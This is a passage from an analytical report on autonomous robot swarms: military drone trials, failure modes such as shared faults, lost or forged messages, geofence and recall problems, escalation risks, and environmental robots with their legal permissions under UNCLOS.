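*Lockheed показала автономную ПВО из самоорганизующихся дронов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how CARI's software responds when a radar and its associated sensors detect a group of drones. The software calculates where to put the barrier and automatically orders interceptors to launch from a truck. The interceptors avoid one another and take up their positions. If the hostile swarm turns, speeds up or splits, the software rearranges the barrier.

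At the final stage, a human operator can switch on terminal guidance. The interceptors then lock on to individual targets and try to intercept them. One operator can manage the whole group from a ground station.

A person permits the attack both here and in the Auterion test, but Auterion's operator also assigned the objectives, while CARI's operator leaves the drones to pair themselves with targets. In the terms used for the oil slick, the CARI operator approves a class of acts. If a friendly drone had strayed into the hostile group, that approval might cover it too, unless the software could tell the difference. Such a mistake would usually be less serious than one in a ground attack, because the intended targets have nobody on board.

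The system now makes more decisions than it did in earlier tests, which the US Department of Homeland Security described in 2024. In those tests, Lockheed Martin's algorithms sorted detected drones into groups and helped estimate a swarm's size, position and direction. The company has since added automatic launch, barrier formation and preparation for interception.

Antipov notes that Lockheed Martin hasn't disclosed how many aircraft took part, how an interceptor disables its target or how many hostile drones the swarm destroyed. The barrier kept working when two interceptors temporarily lost their connection, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how many interceptors there were, because it would be much more impressive with six than with sixty.

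### A Swedish drone that chose for itself

The clearest example of unaided choice in the 2026 trials involves only one drone. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied software for a BAE Systems Bofors loitering munition, a drone that searches an area before attacking. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that at a winter demonstration the drone detected several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. NATO's involvement was limited to €100,000 in development funding, training and access to test sites for one of Scaleout's projects.

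People set the mission's parameters beforehand, including the type of vehicle to engage, and pressed a button to start the mission. The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn, as Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Within those limits, the drone selected which object to strike.

In a similar flight described in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company's software scores each detected object using criteria that people can configure for the mission, and the object with the highest score becomes the target. If a more important object appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without consulting the operator. Whoever starts the mission therefore knows what kind of object the drone will look for, but can't know which one it will attack.

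A pilot stood by as a failsafe at the winter demonstration. The drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320, so the pilot had at most two minutes after the search to notice a mistake and intervene, about as long as the coastguard officer needed to examine one patch of oil. The drone can attack without a radio link, but the pilot needs one to intervene, so heavy jamming would move the pilot from on the loop to out of the loop.

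One successful demonstration is also weak evidence of how often the drone would choose correctly. A test range has few of the things that make target recognition dangerous in war, such as civilian lorries, wrecks and soldiers trying to surrender.

### Claims about China

RUSI observes that predictions of Chinese drone swarms in an invasion of Taiwan sometimes draw on China's light shows, whose drones follow an entirely preset program. The shows are evidence only that China can build, launch and position large numbers of drones, though that ability would matter in a war.

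The Zhejiang University flight through a bamboo forest is firmer evidence because the researchers published their method as well as pictures. The flight was civilian research and involved no targets, so it demonstrates group navigation but doesn't show what the Chinese military has fielded.

State television could also show a mass launch, and viewers could count the drones. But like any video of drones in formation, the footage wouldn't show how the drones were controlled or who chose the targets. A claim about how many drones one soldier can control needs the same details as a Western manufacturer's claim, including how many separate decisions that soldier made.

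### The systems compared

"Not stated" in the table means that the named accounts don't give the information.

| System | Machines | What people decide | What the machines decide | Use | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix | 103 | When to launch; no targets described | Formation and adjustment to gains and losses | Trial, 2016 | US Department of Defense |
| Israeli swarm in Gaza | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Combat, 2021 | The Straits Times |
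| Swarmer's small group | 3 | The target | How the bombers engage it | Combat, reported from 2025 | The Straits Times; Fink and Westlake, who are developers, describe similar systems |
| Swarmer's larger groups | Up to 25 | Not stated | Not stated | Trial | The company, through The Straits Times |
| Pasika | Not stated | The waiting area, the targets and when to attack | Routes to the waiting area | Combat | A National Guard operator, through The Straits Times |
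| V2U | Not stated | Not stated; possibly the list of targets | Which drone takes which target | Attack drone; no particular attack described | The Straits Times |
| Auterion's swarm | 3 | Objectives and permission to attack | Navigation, formation and guidance | Live-fire trial; possibly combat | The company, through Inside Unmanned Systems and Defence Industry Europe; The Straits Times on possible combat use |
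| British test bed | 8 | Not stated | Not stated | Trial, 2026 | Dstl |
| AUKUS swarms | Up to 6 at a time | The area, the mission and the rules | How to divide and scan the area; which objects to flag | Trial, 2026 | Australian Department of Defence; British Army |
| CARI | Not stated | Whether to begin the final intercept | When to launch, where to form the barrier and which targets to pursue | Trial, 2026 | Lockheed Martin; Antipov |
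| Swedish drone | 1 | The map, the type of target and when to start | Which object to strike | Trial, 2026 | Tom's Hardware; Amir |

### Are fully autonomous swarms already at war?

Fink and Westlake say that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems, while RUSI says that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a swarm. Fink and Westlake include systems that let one operator supervise several coordinated drones. RUSI calls this "single operator, multi-platform" operation and reserves battlefield swarming for groups that react to new situations by themselves. A Ukrainian specialist described a combat swarm of that kind to RUSI as "the holy grail", which suggests that none was yet in service.

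The number of drones in an attack also doesn't show whether they coordinated with each other. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described "massive" Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. That is possible, but ordinary crews could also fly that many drones without any coordination among the drones. If the attacks lasted long enough for each crew to fly ten drones in turn, 30 to 40 crews would be enough.

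Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases, also used many drones that did not form a swarm. RUSI counts 117 partially autonomous drones and calls the attack "swarm-like", but the drones did not coordinate with one another. People had chosen the bombers in advance, though onboard software could take over when a drone lost its signal.

To count as a fully autonomous swarm at war, drones would have to coordinate with one another, choose targets without human help and be used in combat. Swarmer's three-drone group has some coordination and has reportedly succeeded in combat, but its operator picks the target. The Swedish drone chose its own target, but it flew alone on a test range. CARI comes closer to combining coordination with target choice, but a person authorizes the final intercept, and Lockheed Martin has only demonstrated the system. The V2U might meet all three conditions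 if its software ranks the targets and it has attacked as a group, but the evidence for both is missing.

The claim that fully autonomous swarms are already fighting is therefore unproven, and the best-documented combat systems are evidence against the claim. Some developers also treat full autonomy as unfinished. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that wants large numbers of drones to find targets on their own, lists target detection and autonomous bombing among its next challenges.

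Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of a confirmed case. An army might not admit that its drones had chosen their own targets, and a company might exaggerate either its drones' independence or the operator's control. Witnesses could see two drones bomb a vehicle without knowing whether a person or a program had selected it. To find out, an investigator would need the mission's records, including what the operator saw and approved and what the drones did afterwards.

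The technical gap may also be small. Scaleout calls swarm coordination the logical next step for its software, with drones dividing up search areas and handing targets to one another. It also says users can run the software at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. The same drone could report a target and wait for orders on one flight, then attack on its own on the next, with no visible change to the aircraft.

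## How a swarm can depart from its commander's intent

A swarm can do something its commander never wanted even if every robot follows its instructions. The commander may have stated the goal badly, or one robot's error may have spread to the others. The radio may have lost a message, or an intruder may have forged one. The robots' interactions can also produce behaviour that nobody saw in testing.

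Some of the best-documented accidents come from drone light shows. Most of these shows aren't swarms, because a central computer choreographs them, but they fly hundreds of aircraft with the same software and safety limits at once. They are therefore good evidence about shared faults and safeguards, though not about emergent behaviour.

### Goals that leave something out

Suppose the coastguard's software scores its drones by how many patches of oil they map per hour. A small patch covers 100 square metres and takes five minutes to map. A large one covers 20,000 square metres and takes half an hour. In an hour, a drone can map either 12 small patches (1,200 square metres) or two large ones (40,000 square metres). Mapping small patches scores six times as much per hour, so the drones map those and leave most of the oil unmapped. Good coordination makes this worse, because the drones share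 out the small patches efficiently.

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* recommends goals that are specific and measurable, include time requirements, and state whether they apply to individual robots or to the whole group. If one robot returns its data after 10 minutes and another after 30, the 20-minute gap can make the information useless. For example, oil drifting at half a metre per second moves 600 metres in that time, so two drones sent to check the same patch might examine different water.

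This is sensible advice, but it wouldn't have prevented the mapping mistake, because "patches per hour" is specific, measurable and timed. The officer also needs to ask how a swarm could score well while doing the job badly.

The framework is conceptual and includes no experiment. A simulation by Choi, Ko and colleagues comes closer to a test. When they stopped rewarding the drones for flocking, the drones stayed at the start. That failure was easy to see, but it is harder to notice when a swarm is busy with the wrong job.

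### Errors that spread

An autonomous boat stalled during a test off California in July 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World as *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the first and vaulted over its deck. A person familiar with the matter blamed this and another accident on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

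Bad data can affect more of a swarm than a collision can. In the earlier consensus example, three drones started with proposals of 2, 6 and 13 kilometres for a meeting point and settled on 7. Suppose a fault makes drone 3 keep broadcasting 13 without adjusting to its neighbour. The other two drones hold 9.7 and 11.0 after ten steps, and 12.0 and 12.4 after twenty. Both eventually reach 13, so the faulty drone sets the meeting point for all three.

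Drone 2 could detect that drone 3's value never changes, but only if an engineer had programmed that check. Engineers can also make robots ignore values that are far from the rest, but the robots may then ignore the only drone that has found the oil.

### Errors that robots share

Robots with the same software can all be wrong at once, even if none of them passes an error to another. If each of 100 robots makes one judgement per mission, with a 1% chance of getting it wrong, the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and ten or more would occur in only about one mission in 13 million.

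Now suppose all the errors come from one fault, such as image software that mistakes algae for oil in a certain light, and that this light occurs in 1% of missions. Nothing goes wrong in the other 99%, but when the light occurs, all 100 robots are wrong.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 errors at once | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |
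| Chance that two robots checking the same patch are both wrong | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Testing the robots one at a time would show a 1% error rate in both cases. The last row matters to an officer who requires two drones to identify oil before the swarm acts, because that rule makes mistakes a hundred times rarer if the errors are independent but no rarer if the drones share a fault.

Drones at a light show in Orlando, Florida, shared a fault in December 2024. Several lost control and fell, and one seriously injured a child, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that the NTSB found the drones never received a file with their final flight data, and that the show's position was seven degrees out. A rotation of that size moves a drone by about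 12 metres if it is 100 metres from the centre. The misalignment also affected a safeguard by bringing the show's geofence, the virtual boundary that drones must not cross, too close to the crowd.

### Lost and forged messages

In August 2025 a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report in Marine Link (2026). Decentralised software does little to prevent such a failure if all the robots' messages pass through one network.

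Large groups can also overload a communications link that works well for a few robots, so a trial with only two might not reveal the problem. Wilkins's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* quotes an assessment that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

A partial loss of contact within a swarm can be harder to notice than a complete outage. A broken link can leave two parts of the swarm with different conclusions. A V2U drone that loses sight of the one ahead may disrupt the order in which the drones behind it attack.

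An attacker could exploit the same weaknesses with forged information. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) imagine 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. An attacker could add robots that report false sensor readings or put fake pollutants in the water. In the meeting-point example, an intruder could bring the other drones to any place it chose by repeatedly broadcasting one value, as the faulty drone did by accident.

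Hunt and Hauert would give genuine bubblebots a signature so they could recognise one another. This could keep out an attacker's robots, but a genuine robot that measured a fake pollutant would still send a false report under a valid signature. The bubblebots would also use a colour such as orange to warn people of unusual patterns. The scenario is hypothetical, so it shows how an attack might work but not how often one would succeed.

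### Why tests miss some behaviour

Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, attributes unwanted group behaviour to interactions among the robots, or between the robots and their operator or surroundings. Even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's initial state. Hälterlein also quotes a Defense Science Board study that found it difficult to predict whether a swarm's adaptations would help or harm a military mission.

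Robots that are harmless alone may cause harm as a group. Hunt and Hauert suggest that 100 bubblebots could disturb animals' feeding habits, or damage boats if they all gathered in one place. Much of the measured evidence on large groups comes from simulation, including Balázs and colleagues' finding that close encounters rose sharply among 5,000 simulated drones.

Testing every possibility quickly becomes impractical. If 20 robots can each be in 10 states, the swarm has 10²⁰ joint states. A computer checking a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years, and each extra robot would multiply the time by ten. Real drones have far more than 10 states, because their position, speed, battery charge and messages all vary, and the order of events matters too.

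If the robots are identical and it doesn't matter which one is in which state, a tester only has to count how many are in each state. That leaves 10,015,005 combinations, which the same computer could check in about a hundredth of a second. But this shortcut doesn't work for most real missions, because robots in different places with different neighbours aren't interchangeable.

Testing a sample of missions can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that occurs in 1% of missions has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 tests. Engineers would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it, and the tests would have to resemble real missions.

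Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of the swarm always has a certain property. For example, engineers might prove that no drone can open its spray valve inside the exclusion zone stored in its memory. The proof covers every state of the model, including states that no tester would think of. It doesn't show that the stored zone matches the real oyster beds, or that the model describes the drone accurately. Similarly, a proof that drones stay inside their geofence wouldn't have shown that the Orlando fence was in the wrong place.

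Engineers can simulate thousands of missions with gales, broken sensors and lost messages. This can help them find faults and estimate how often they occur, but only under the conditions they include. Hunt and Hauert recommend that engineers formally verify safety-critical swarm behaviour or test it thoroughly in both simulation and reality.

During the mission, runtime limits block any action that would break a set rule. They can stop a dangerous action even if nobody predicted its cause. However, they cover only what the robots can measure, and a limit on the whole group may depend on communication.

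Suppose the officer allows 200 litres of dispersant for the mission. If twenty drones share a running total, a drone that loses contact can't track how much the others have sprayed. Engineers could instead give each drone its own limit of 10 litres, which would keep the total within 200 litres even if every radio failed. But if only five drones found oil, they could spray no more than 50 litres between them.

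### Fences, deadlines and recall

Geographic limits need a margin. A drone flying at 8 metres per second travels 8 metres if it takes a second to react, then another 16 if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If satellite positioning can be wrong by 3 metres, the geofence has to be at least 27 metres inside the boundary the drone must not cross, or further in strong wind.

A geofence also depends on accurate position data. During the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, 89 drones fell at Darling Harbour. Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* quotes a statement that the drones began emergency landings because of poor positional accuracy and that none left the safety boundary. In Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*, a witness says that drones crashed onto a marina within metres of people and that they looked well outside their flying zones.

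Both accounts could be true if the safety boundary was wider than the witness assumed. Flight logs might resolve this, but they would be less conclusive if they were based on the same faulty positions. A fleet-wide positioning fault can make every drone's geofence unreliable at once.

A robot needs only a working clock to enforce a time limit on its approval to act. At 8 metres per second, a drone can travel 4.8 kilometres in ten minutes. Halving the time halves that distance and cuts the area the drone could reach to a quarter. Time limits also stop an old approval from covering circumstances that have changed. But they don't prevent harm in the first minute, and the robot still needs a safe action to take when its time runs out.

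Recalling a swarm depends on a person noticing the problem and acting in time. In July 2023 a pilot launched 500 drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. Several were visibly out of position, and errors on the control computer also showed this, but the drones automatically began moving to the show area, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*.

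The Docklands show lost 427 drones. Australian Aviation says the ATSB blamed strong winds and found that the pilot didn't know the control software could display the wind speed affecting the drones. The ATSB's summary, *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), stresses good checklists and familiarity with everything the system can do. An automatic check could also have held the drones back until enough of them were in position, without relying on the pilot to stop them.

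A recall message can also fail to arrive. If each of 100 drones has a 99% chance of receiving it, there is a 63% chance that at least one won't. Sending it three times cuts that to about 0.01% if the failures are independent, but repetition doesn't help a drone if a headland keeps blocking the signal.

### What robots do after losing contact

Engineers have to choose a default behaviour for robots that lose their link to the commander. Each of the usual choices has its own risk.

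| Default | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | People can recover and check the robots | Robots crowd the same route and landing site, or run out of power on the way |
| Continue | The mission can succeed without a link | Robots act on an old approval and nobody can stop them |
| Stop | Robots take no further part in the mission | A boat becomes an obstacle, or a drone lands on people or in water |

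Stopping can be dangerous at sea. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a Wall Street Journal account of a Navy exercise in May 2025 with 30 drone boats. During the launch, the boats did not accept their inputs and switched themselves to idle, so they drifted where other vessels might hit them. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned that people could die unless someone corrected the software configuration.

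A default action that is safe in one place can cause losses in another. After the Melbourne accident, a member of the show's team told Australian Aviation that the drones had done exactly what they should after a technical fault, which was to land, but acknowledged that they were over water (*ATSB investigates after hundreds of drones plunge into Yarra River*).

Returning home gets harder as the swarm grows. If one drone can land every ten seconds, 100 drones need nearly 17 minutes, so those at the back of the queue would fall if they had only ten minutes of battery left. The drones could land in several places, but someone would have to prepare those places before launch.

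An enemy can also jam the radio to exploit what the drones are set to do when they lose contact. Jamming ends the attack if they are set to return home, and it stops their commander from calling them off if they are set to continue.

A drone's default response to losing contact can differ for each function. A coastguard drone could stop spraying immediately, keep avoiding other aircraft, take photographs for ten minutes in case the link returned, and then fly home. This would reduce the risk of spraying under an outdated approval without causing the drone to crash into the sea.

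### Hunt and Hauert's checklist

Hunt and Hauert want engineers to answer ten questions satisfactorily before they deploy a swarm:

1. **Ethics:** Is this an ethical use of a swarm?
2. **Law:** Does the swarm comply with the rules that apply where it will operate?
3. **Accountability:** Can people analyse its failures?
4. **User interaction:** Can users prevent unwanted behaviour?
5. **Physical harm from a robot:** Could one robot injure people or animals, or damage the environment?
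6. **Physical harm from the swarm:** Could the group's emergent behaviour do so?
7. **Behavioural harm from a robot:** Could one robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe?
8. **Behavioural harm from the swarm:** Could a failure of the group's behaviour make it unsafe?
9. **Security of a robot:** Could someone hack it?
10. **Security of the swarm:** Could someone subvert the group's behaviour?

For accountability, Hunt and Hauert suggest a "black box" that would store recent sensor readings, messages and actions. An external camera could record the swarm as a whole. In the harbour example, a single bubblebot with a noisy sensor might flash misleading colours and worry local people. If the whole group failed, it might leave pollution undetected or disrupt the harbour with false alarms.

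The checklist's main strength is that it separates harm by one robot from harm by the group, since testing one robot doesn't show that a hundred are safe together. But the answers to its questions can conflict. Hunt and Hauert would stop the bubblebots by broadcasting a message that sends them to one area for collection, but they also warn that crowding could damage boats. The recall procedure would therefore need its own safety test.

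The ten questions don't specifically cover what the robots do if the stop message doesn't arrive, or whether one fault could affect them all. Judging by the Navy's boats and the Orlando show, engineers should add both. Hunt and Hauert call the list preliminary and their harbour exercise theoretical, so engineers can use the list to look for hazards but not to certify that a swarm is safe.

### Could opposing swarms escalate by themselves?

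When two hostile swarms meet, each one reacts to the other's software, which its own commander has never tested. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that this could turn a crisis into a war. Swarms close to each other might have only a split second to evade an attack or strike back before being destroyed. If one swarm's software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, its response could provoke a real attack.

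A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a false alarm indicates that 10 drones are coming, and each side responds with 20% more drones than it estimates the other has sent. The tenth response would be 62 drones, and the twentieth would be 383. At two seconds per response, all twenty would take 40 seconds, a third of the time the coastguard officer needed to examine one patch of oil. If each side instead responded with 20% fewer drones, the tenth response would be about one drone.

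Altmann and Sauer point to similar feedback in commerce. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. High-speed trading programs also played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed until circuit breakers suspended trading. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces could adapt such circuit breakers for military AI.

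Traders on a stock exchange are all under one authority, but rival armies are not, so an army that paused its own swarm might lose it. People caught false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War, but Altmann and Sauer note that they had 10 to 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and hours for bombers.

There are good reasons to doubt that opposing swarms would behave like trading programs. The case that they would rests on analogies and imagined crises, such as the five scenarios in Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, not on any recorded clash between swarms. Drones also move more slowly than share orders, and their supply is limited. Two swarms 5 kilometres apart, each flying at 20 metres per second, would take about two minutes to meet. Commanders could gain time by keeping the swarms apart, although this may not be possible in a crowded battle.

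Some swarms also need a person's permission to attack, as Auterion's and Lockheed Martin's did in their demonstrations. That person can break the chain of responses if they have enough time to refuse. Altmann and Sauer accept that swarms won't necessarily cause escalation, and that the mechanism they describe wouldn't apply against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they are non-escalatory because they reduce the risk to soldiers, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication. A government that loses ten drones may well feel less pressure to retaliate than one that loses ten pilots. Altmann and Sauer draw the opposite conclusion, because leaders may use force more readily if they aren't risking their own troops. Both could be right, in which case there would be more clashes but each would be less likely to escalate.

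A fight between drones becomes a war only if people or other weapons respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that AI is unlikely to transform strategy on its own, but that it could add to the destabilising effects of existing weapons. It also argues that a state's beliefs about military AI may matter as much as what the technology can do.

The danger is therefore greatest where swarms threaten nuclear forces. Johnson warns in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare* that nuclear-armed powers could feel they had to use their weapons or lose them. A government that believed a swarm could find its missile submarines might act on that fear before the swarm had attacked anything. A circuit breaker in the swarm's software would do little to reassure that government.

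## Environmental swarms and the permissions they need

An environmental platform is a robot that measures conditions in the sea, on land or in the air, such as a glider that records water temperature, or physically alters them, such as a drone that sprays dispersant. Either kind may need permission from someone outside the mission. A coastguard officer can authorise twenty drones to treat an oil slick, but a park authority may still forbid spraying on a reef, and a neighbouring country may refuse to let the drones into its waters.

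### Adaptive sampling in Monterey Bay

In adaptive sampling, earlier measurements help determine where robots measure next. In August 2006, researchers tested this with ten underwater gliders in a 22-by-40-kilometre area off Monterey Bay, California. Leonard, Paley and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet*, call the test the largest and longest deployment of coordinated underwater robots they knew of.

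A glider is about two metres long and has no propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that movement into slow forward motion, usually 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second. Four gliders patrolled the edge of the area, with a human pilot adjusting when they turned back. The other six travelled round loops inside it, in a repeating process:

1. **Measure.** Each glider recorded temperature, salinity and signs of plankton as it dived and climbed.
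2. **Report.** About every three hours it surfaced, found its position by satellite and sent its data ashore.
3. **Find the gaps.** A computer estimated how uncertain the map was at each point.
4. **Steer.** A program at Princeton University calculated new waypoints for each glider from the positions of its neighbours.
5. **Revise the pattern.** People examined the results and the ocean forecasts, and changed the loops if necessary.

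For the third step, the researchers assumed that two readings become less alike as they get further apart in space and time. Their correlation was

c = e^(−d/22 − t/2.2)

where d is the distance in kilometres and t is the time in days. If the sensors are perfect, one reading removes a share c² of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) at another point. A simultaneous reading 2 kilometres away removes 83% of it, one 11 kilometres away removes 37%, and one 22 kilometres away removes 14%. A second glider close to the first therefore adds little, which is why the spacing mattered.

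The gliders had no leader. If a current slowed one of them, it took a shorter path inside its loop to catch up, and its neighbour took a wider path to avoid overtaking it. Each glider's course depended on only a few of the others, but one computer on shore did the calculations for all six, much as one ground computer did for the five drones in Toulouse.

The team used 14 patterns over 24 days and interrupted the automatic control only to change the pattern. In early August a current grew so strong that four of the five gliders then in the water almost stopped. The team reversed the gliders' direction. One pair recovered its spacing, but the other pair needed another change of pattern. Later the team split one loop in two to look for cold water rising over an underwater canyon.

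The six gliders operated under mission-level command, with no one approving individual dives. They collected 10,619 profiles, each a set of readings from one dive or climb. Approving each dive would have achieved little, since a dive in the wrong place wasted time but did no obvious harm.

The experiment is good evidence that coordination can survive weeks at sea, even with leaks and a broken rudder, but weaker evidence of the maps' accuracy. The researchers' score used the assumed correlation to measure how well the gliders covered the area, and didn't test the map against the real ocean. The experiment also had no uncoordinated fleet for comparison, although uncoordinated gliders had bunched together in strong currents during an experiment in 2003.

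To follow a plume of pollution or algae, the group must also work out which way the concentration rises. Suppose one glider reads 4, another a kilometre to the east reads 6, and a third a kilometre north of the first reads 5. The concentration rises by 2 per kilometre to the east and 1 per kilometre to the north, so the group should head roughly east-north-east. Fiorelli, Leonard and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-AUV Control and Adaptive Sampling in Monterey Bay*, reported on the 2003 trials, in which three gliders moved in triangular formation to estimate such gradients. In a separate trial, one glider followed a drifting instrument for a day, as it might follow a patch of water containing algae. These trials demonstrated parts of plume-following, but no group tracked a real plume from start to finish.

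### Robots that would organise themselves

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and their partners want marine robots to do more of the planning. In 2025 they proposed "autonomous robotic organisations", in which underwater robots, boats, drones and small satellites would form teams, then regroup and replan when conditions changed. Human operators would still set the missions, the researchers write in *The future of marine operations*, published by Norwegian SciTech News.

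The self-organisation is still a proposal. In Svalbard in 2022, the researchers tested an "observation pyramid", in which a satellite, a flying drone, an uncrewed boat and underwater robots observed the spring algal bloom in the same fjord at the same time. The test showed that very different machines can work on one survey, but not that they can divide themselves into teams or rewrite the plan without people.

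The researchers expect such groups to cover large areas for much less money than ships, but their article gives no figures. Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, is a main backer and already uses robots to inspect offshore equipment, so the proposal has commercial as well as scientific aims.

Even without self-organisation, the number of marine robots may grow quickly. In Britain, the National Oceanography Centre's *WP4 Future marine autonomous systems* recommends a national fleet of more than 200 gliders and 25 long-range underwater vehicles by 2035. It also recommends software that can pilot the long-range vehicles. A permit system that can handle one research ship would then have to handle hundreds of slow robots, many at sea for months.

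### Robots that kill starfish

COTSbot and RangerBot intervene in the environment, but they are individual robots, not swarms. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology in Australia built them to find crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral and can strip a reef during an outbreak. COTSbot, unveiled in 2015, recognises a starfish with its camera and kills it by injecting bile salts. RangerBot, a smaller successor from 2018, can also monitor reef health.

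For COTSbot's first trials on the Great Barrier Reef, the engineers planned to have a person confirm that each target was a crown-of-thorns starfish before the robot could inject it. They intended the robot to work alone later and to save pictures of doubtful objects for a person to check. Instead of approving each injection, people would then approve in advance the injection of anything that the software confidently identified as a crown-of-thorns starfish.

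A cull in the marine park also needs permission from the park's managers. That permission covers a programme of work rather than each starfish, so even in the supervised trials it was broader than the supervisors' approval.

Sharing the job among many robots would change both. Suppose each robot finds a starfish every two minutes and a person needs ten seconds to check the picture. By the fan-out formula, one person can keep up with at most 120/10 + 1 = 13 robots. With twenty robots, some would have to wait beside their starfish. The robots would also need to send the pictures, which is difficult because radio travels only a short distance through seawater. A cable solves this for one robot, but twenty cables could easily tangle.

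The total number of starfish killed would also matter more with a swarm. Crown-of-thorns starfish are native to the reef, so managers want to control outbreaks without wiping out the species. For example, managers might want to leave 250 of the 3,000 starfish on a 50-hectare reef. A robot that carries 200 doses and makes one dive a day would need 14 days to kill the other 2,750, and divers could count the survivors along the way. Twenty such robots would carry 4,000 doses and could kill every starfish on the first day. The single robot's small tank acts as an accidental safety limit, so a swarm would need a deliberate limit on the whole group.

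A reviewer could check a random sample of injections instead of approving each one. If a sample of 299 contained no mistakes, an error rate of 1% or more would be unlikely. But this check comes after the injections, so it can only stop a faulty swarm from killing more animals.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Justin Donhauser (2018) argue in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* that robot ethicists had paid almost no attention to machines like these. They distinguish robots that people use to study or protect the environment from "ecobots", which take on a role within an ecosystem. A robot that hunts starfish does some of a predator's work, so judging it only by whether it injects the right animal ignores its effect on the rest of the reef.

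The case for such robots is that coral may die while people wait for a better remedy. Human divers already kill the starfish by injection, and a robot could work at night or where diving is dangerous. But a successful cull doesn't remove the causes of an outbreak, and managers could come to depend on a fleet they have to maintain indefinitely. Approval could therefore include an end date. It could also require a count of living coral as well as dead starfish, because the robots may kill starfish reliably without helping the coral recover.

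### A plume that crosses a border

A university might have ten gliders following a plume of toxic algae that is drifting towards another country's waters at 1.8 kilometres an hour. If the plume is 18 kilometres from those waters, it will arrive in ten hours.

Those waters are the neighbour's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its coast. Foreign ships may generally sail through it freely, but research there requires consent under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Three of the treaty's articles matter here:

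- **Article 246** gives the coastal state the right to authorise research. It should normally consent to peaceful projects that increase scientific knowledge, without unreasonable delay. It may refuse projects that bear directly on natural resources or introduce harmful substances into the sea, among others.
- **Article 248** requires the researchers' government to describe the project at least six months before it starts, including the methods, the equipment and the precise area.
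- **Article 252** allows the project to begin after those six months unless, within four months of receiving the description, the coastal state refuses, asks for more information or raises certain other objections.

Six months is about 4,400 hours, or 440 times as long as the university has. Article 252 works like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since the project goes ahead unless someone objects in time, but the objection period is four months. The article doesn't apply in the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast. Researchers need express consent there.

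The articles also set different rules for measurement and intervention. A coastal state should normally consent to gliders that record temperature, but it may refuse drones that spray dispersant if it considers the chemical harmful. It may also be able to refuse measurement if the readings would help someone find fish or oil.

The university can't solve the problem just by telling its gliders to stop at the border. A glider swimming at 0.4 metres per second with a current of 0.5 metres per second travels 9.7 kilometres in the three hours between surfacings, so the university has to send the order while the glider is still about ten kilometres from the border. Even if the glider then turns round, the current still carries it towards the border at 0.1 metres per second, or 360 metres an hour.

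The Monterey Bay results suggest that this could easily happen. A tenth of the currents the inner gliders measured were faster than the gliders' expected speed of 0.32 metres per second. Strong currents pushed some of the outer gliders out of the study area. In a tenth of cases, the inner gliders surfaced more than 2 kilometres from where the software had predicted. A virtual fence works for a drone that can brake, but currents may carry a slow glider across one even if its software works correctly.

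The university could have asked for permission before the plume appeared, but Article 248 requires the request to specify a precise area, and nobody knows where the next plume will go. If a plume can drift in any direction at half a metre per second, after a day it could be anywhere within 43 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 5,900 square kilometres. After five days the area is 25 times larger. A state might accept the smaller area but object to the larger one, especially if it includes a naval base.

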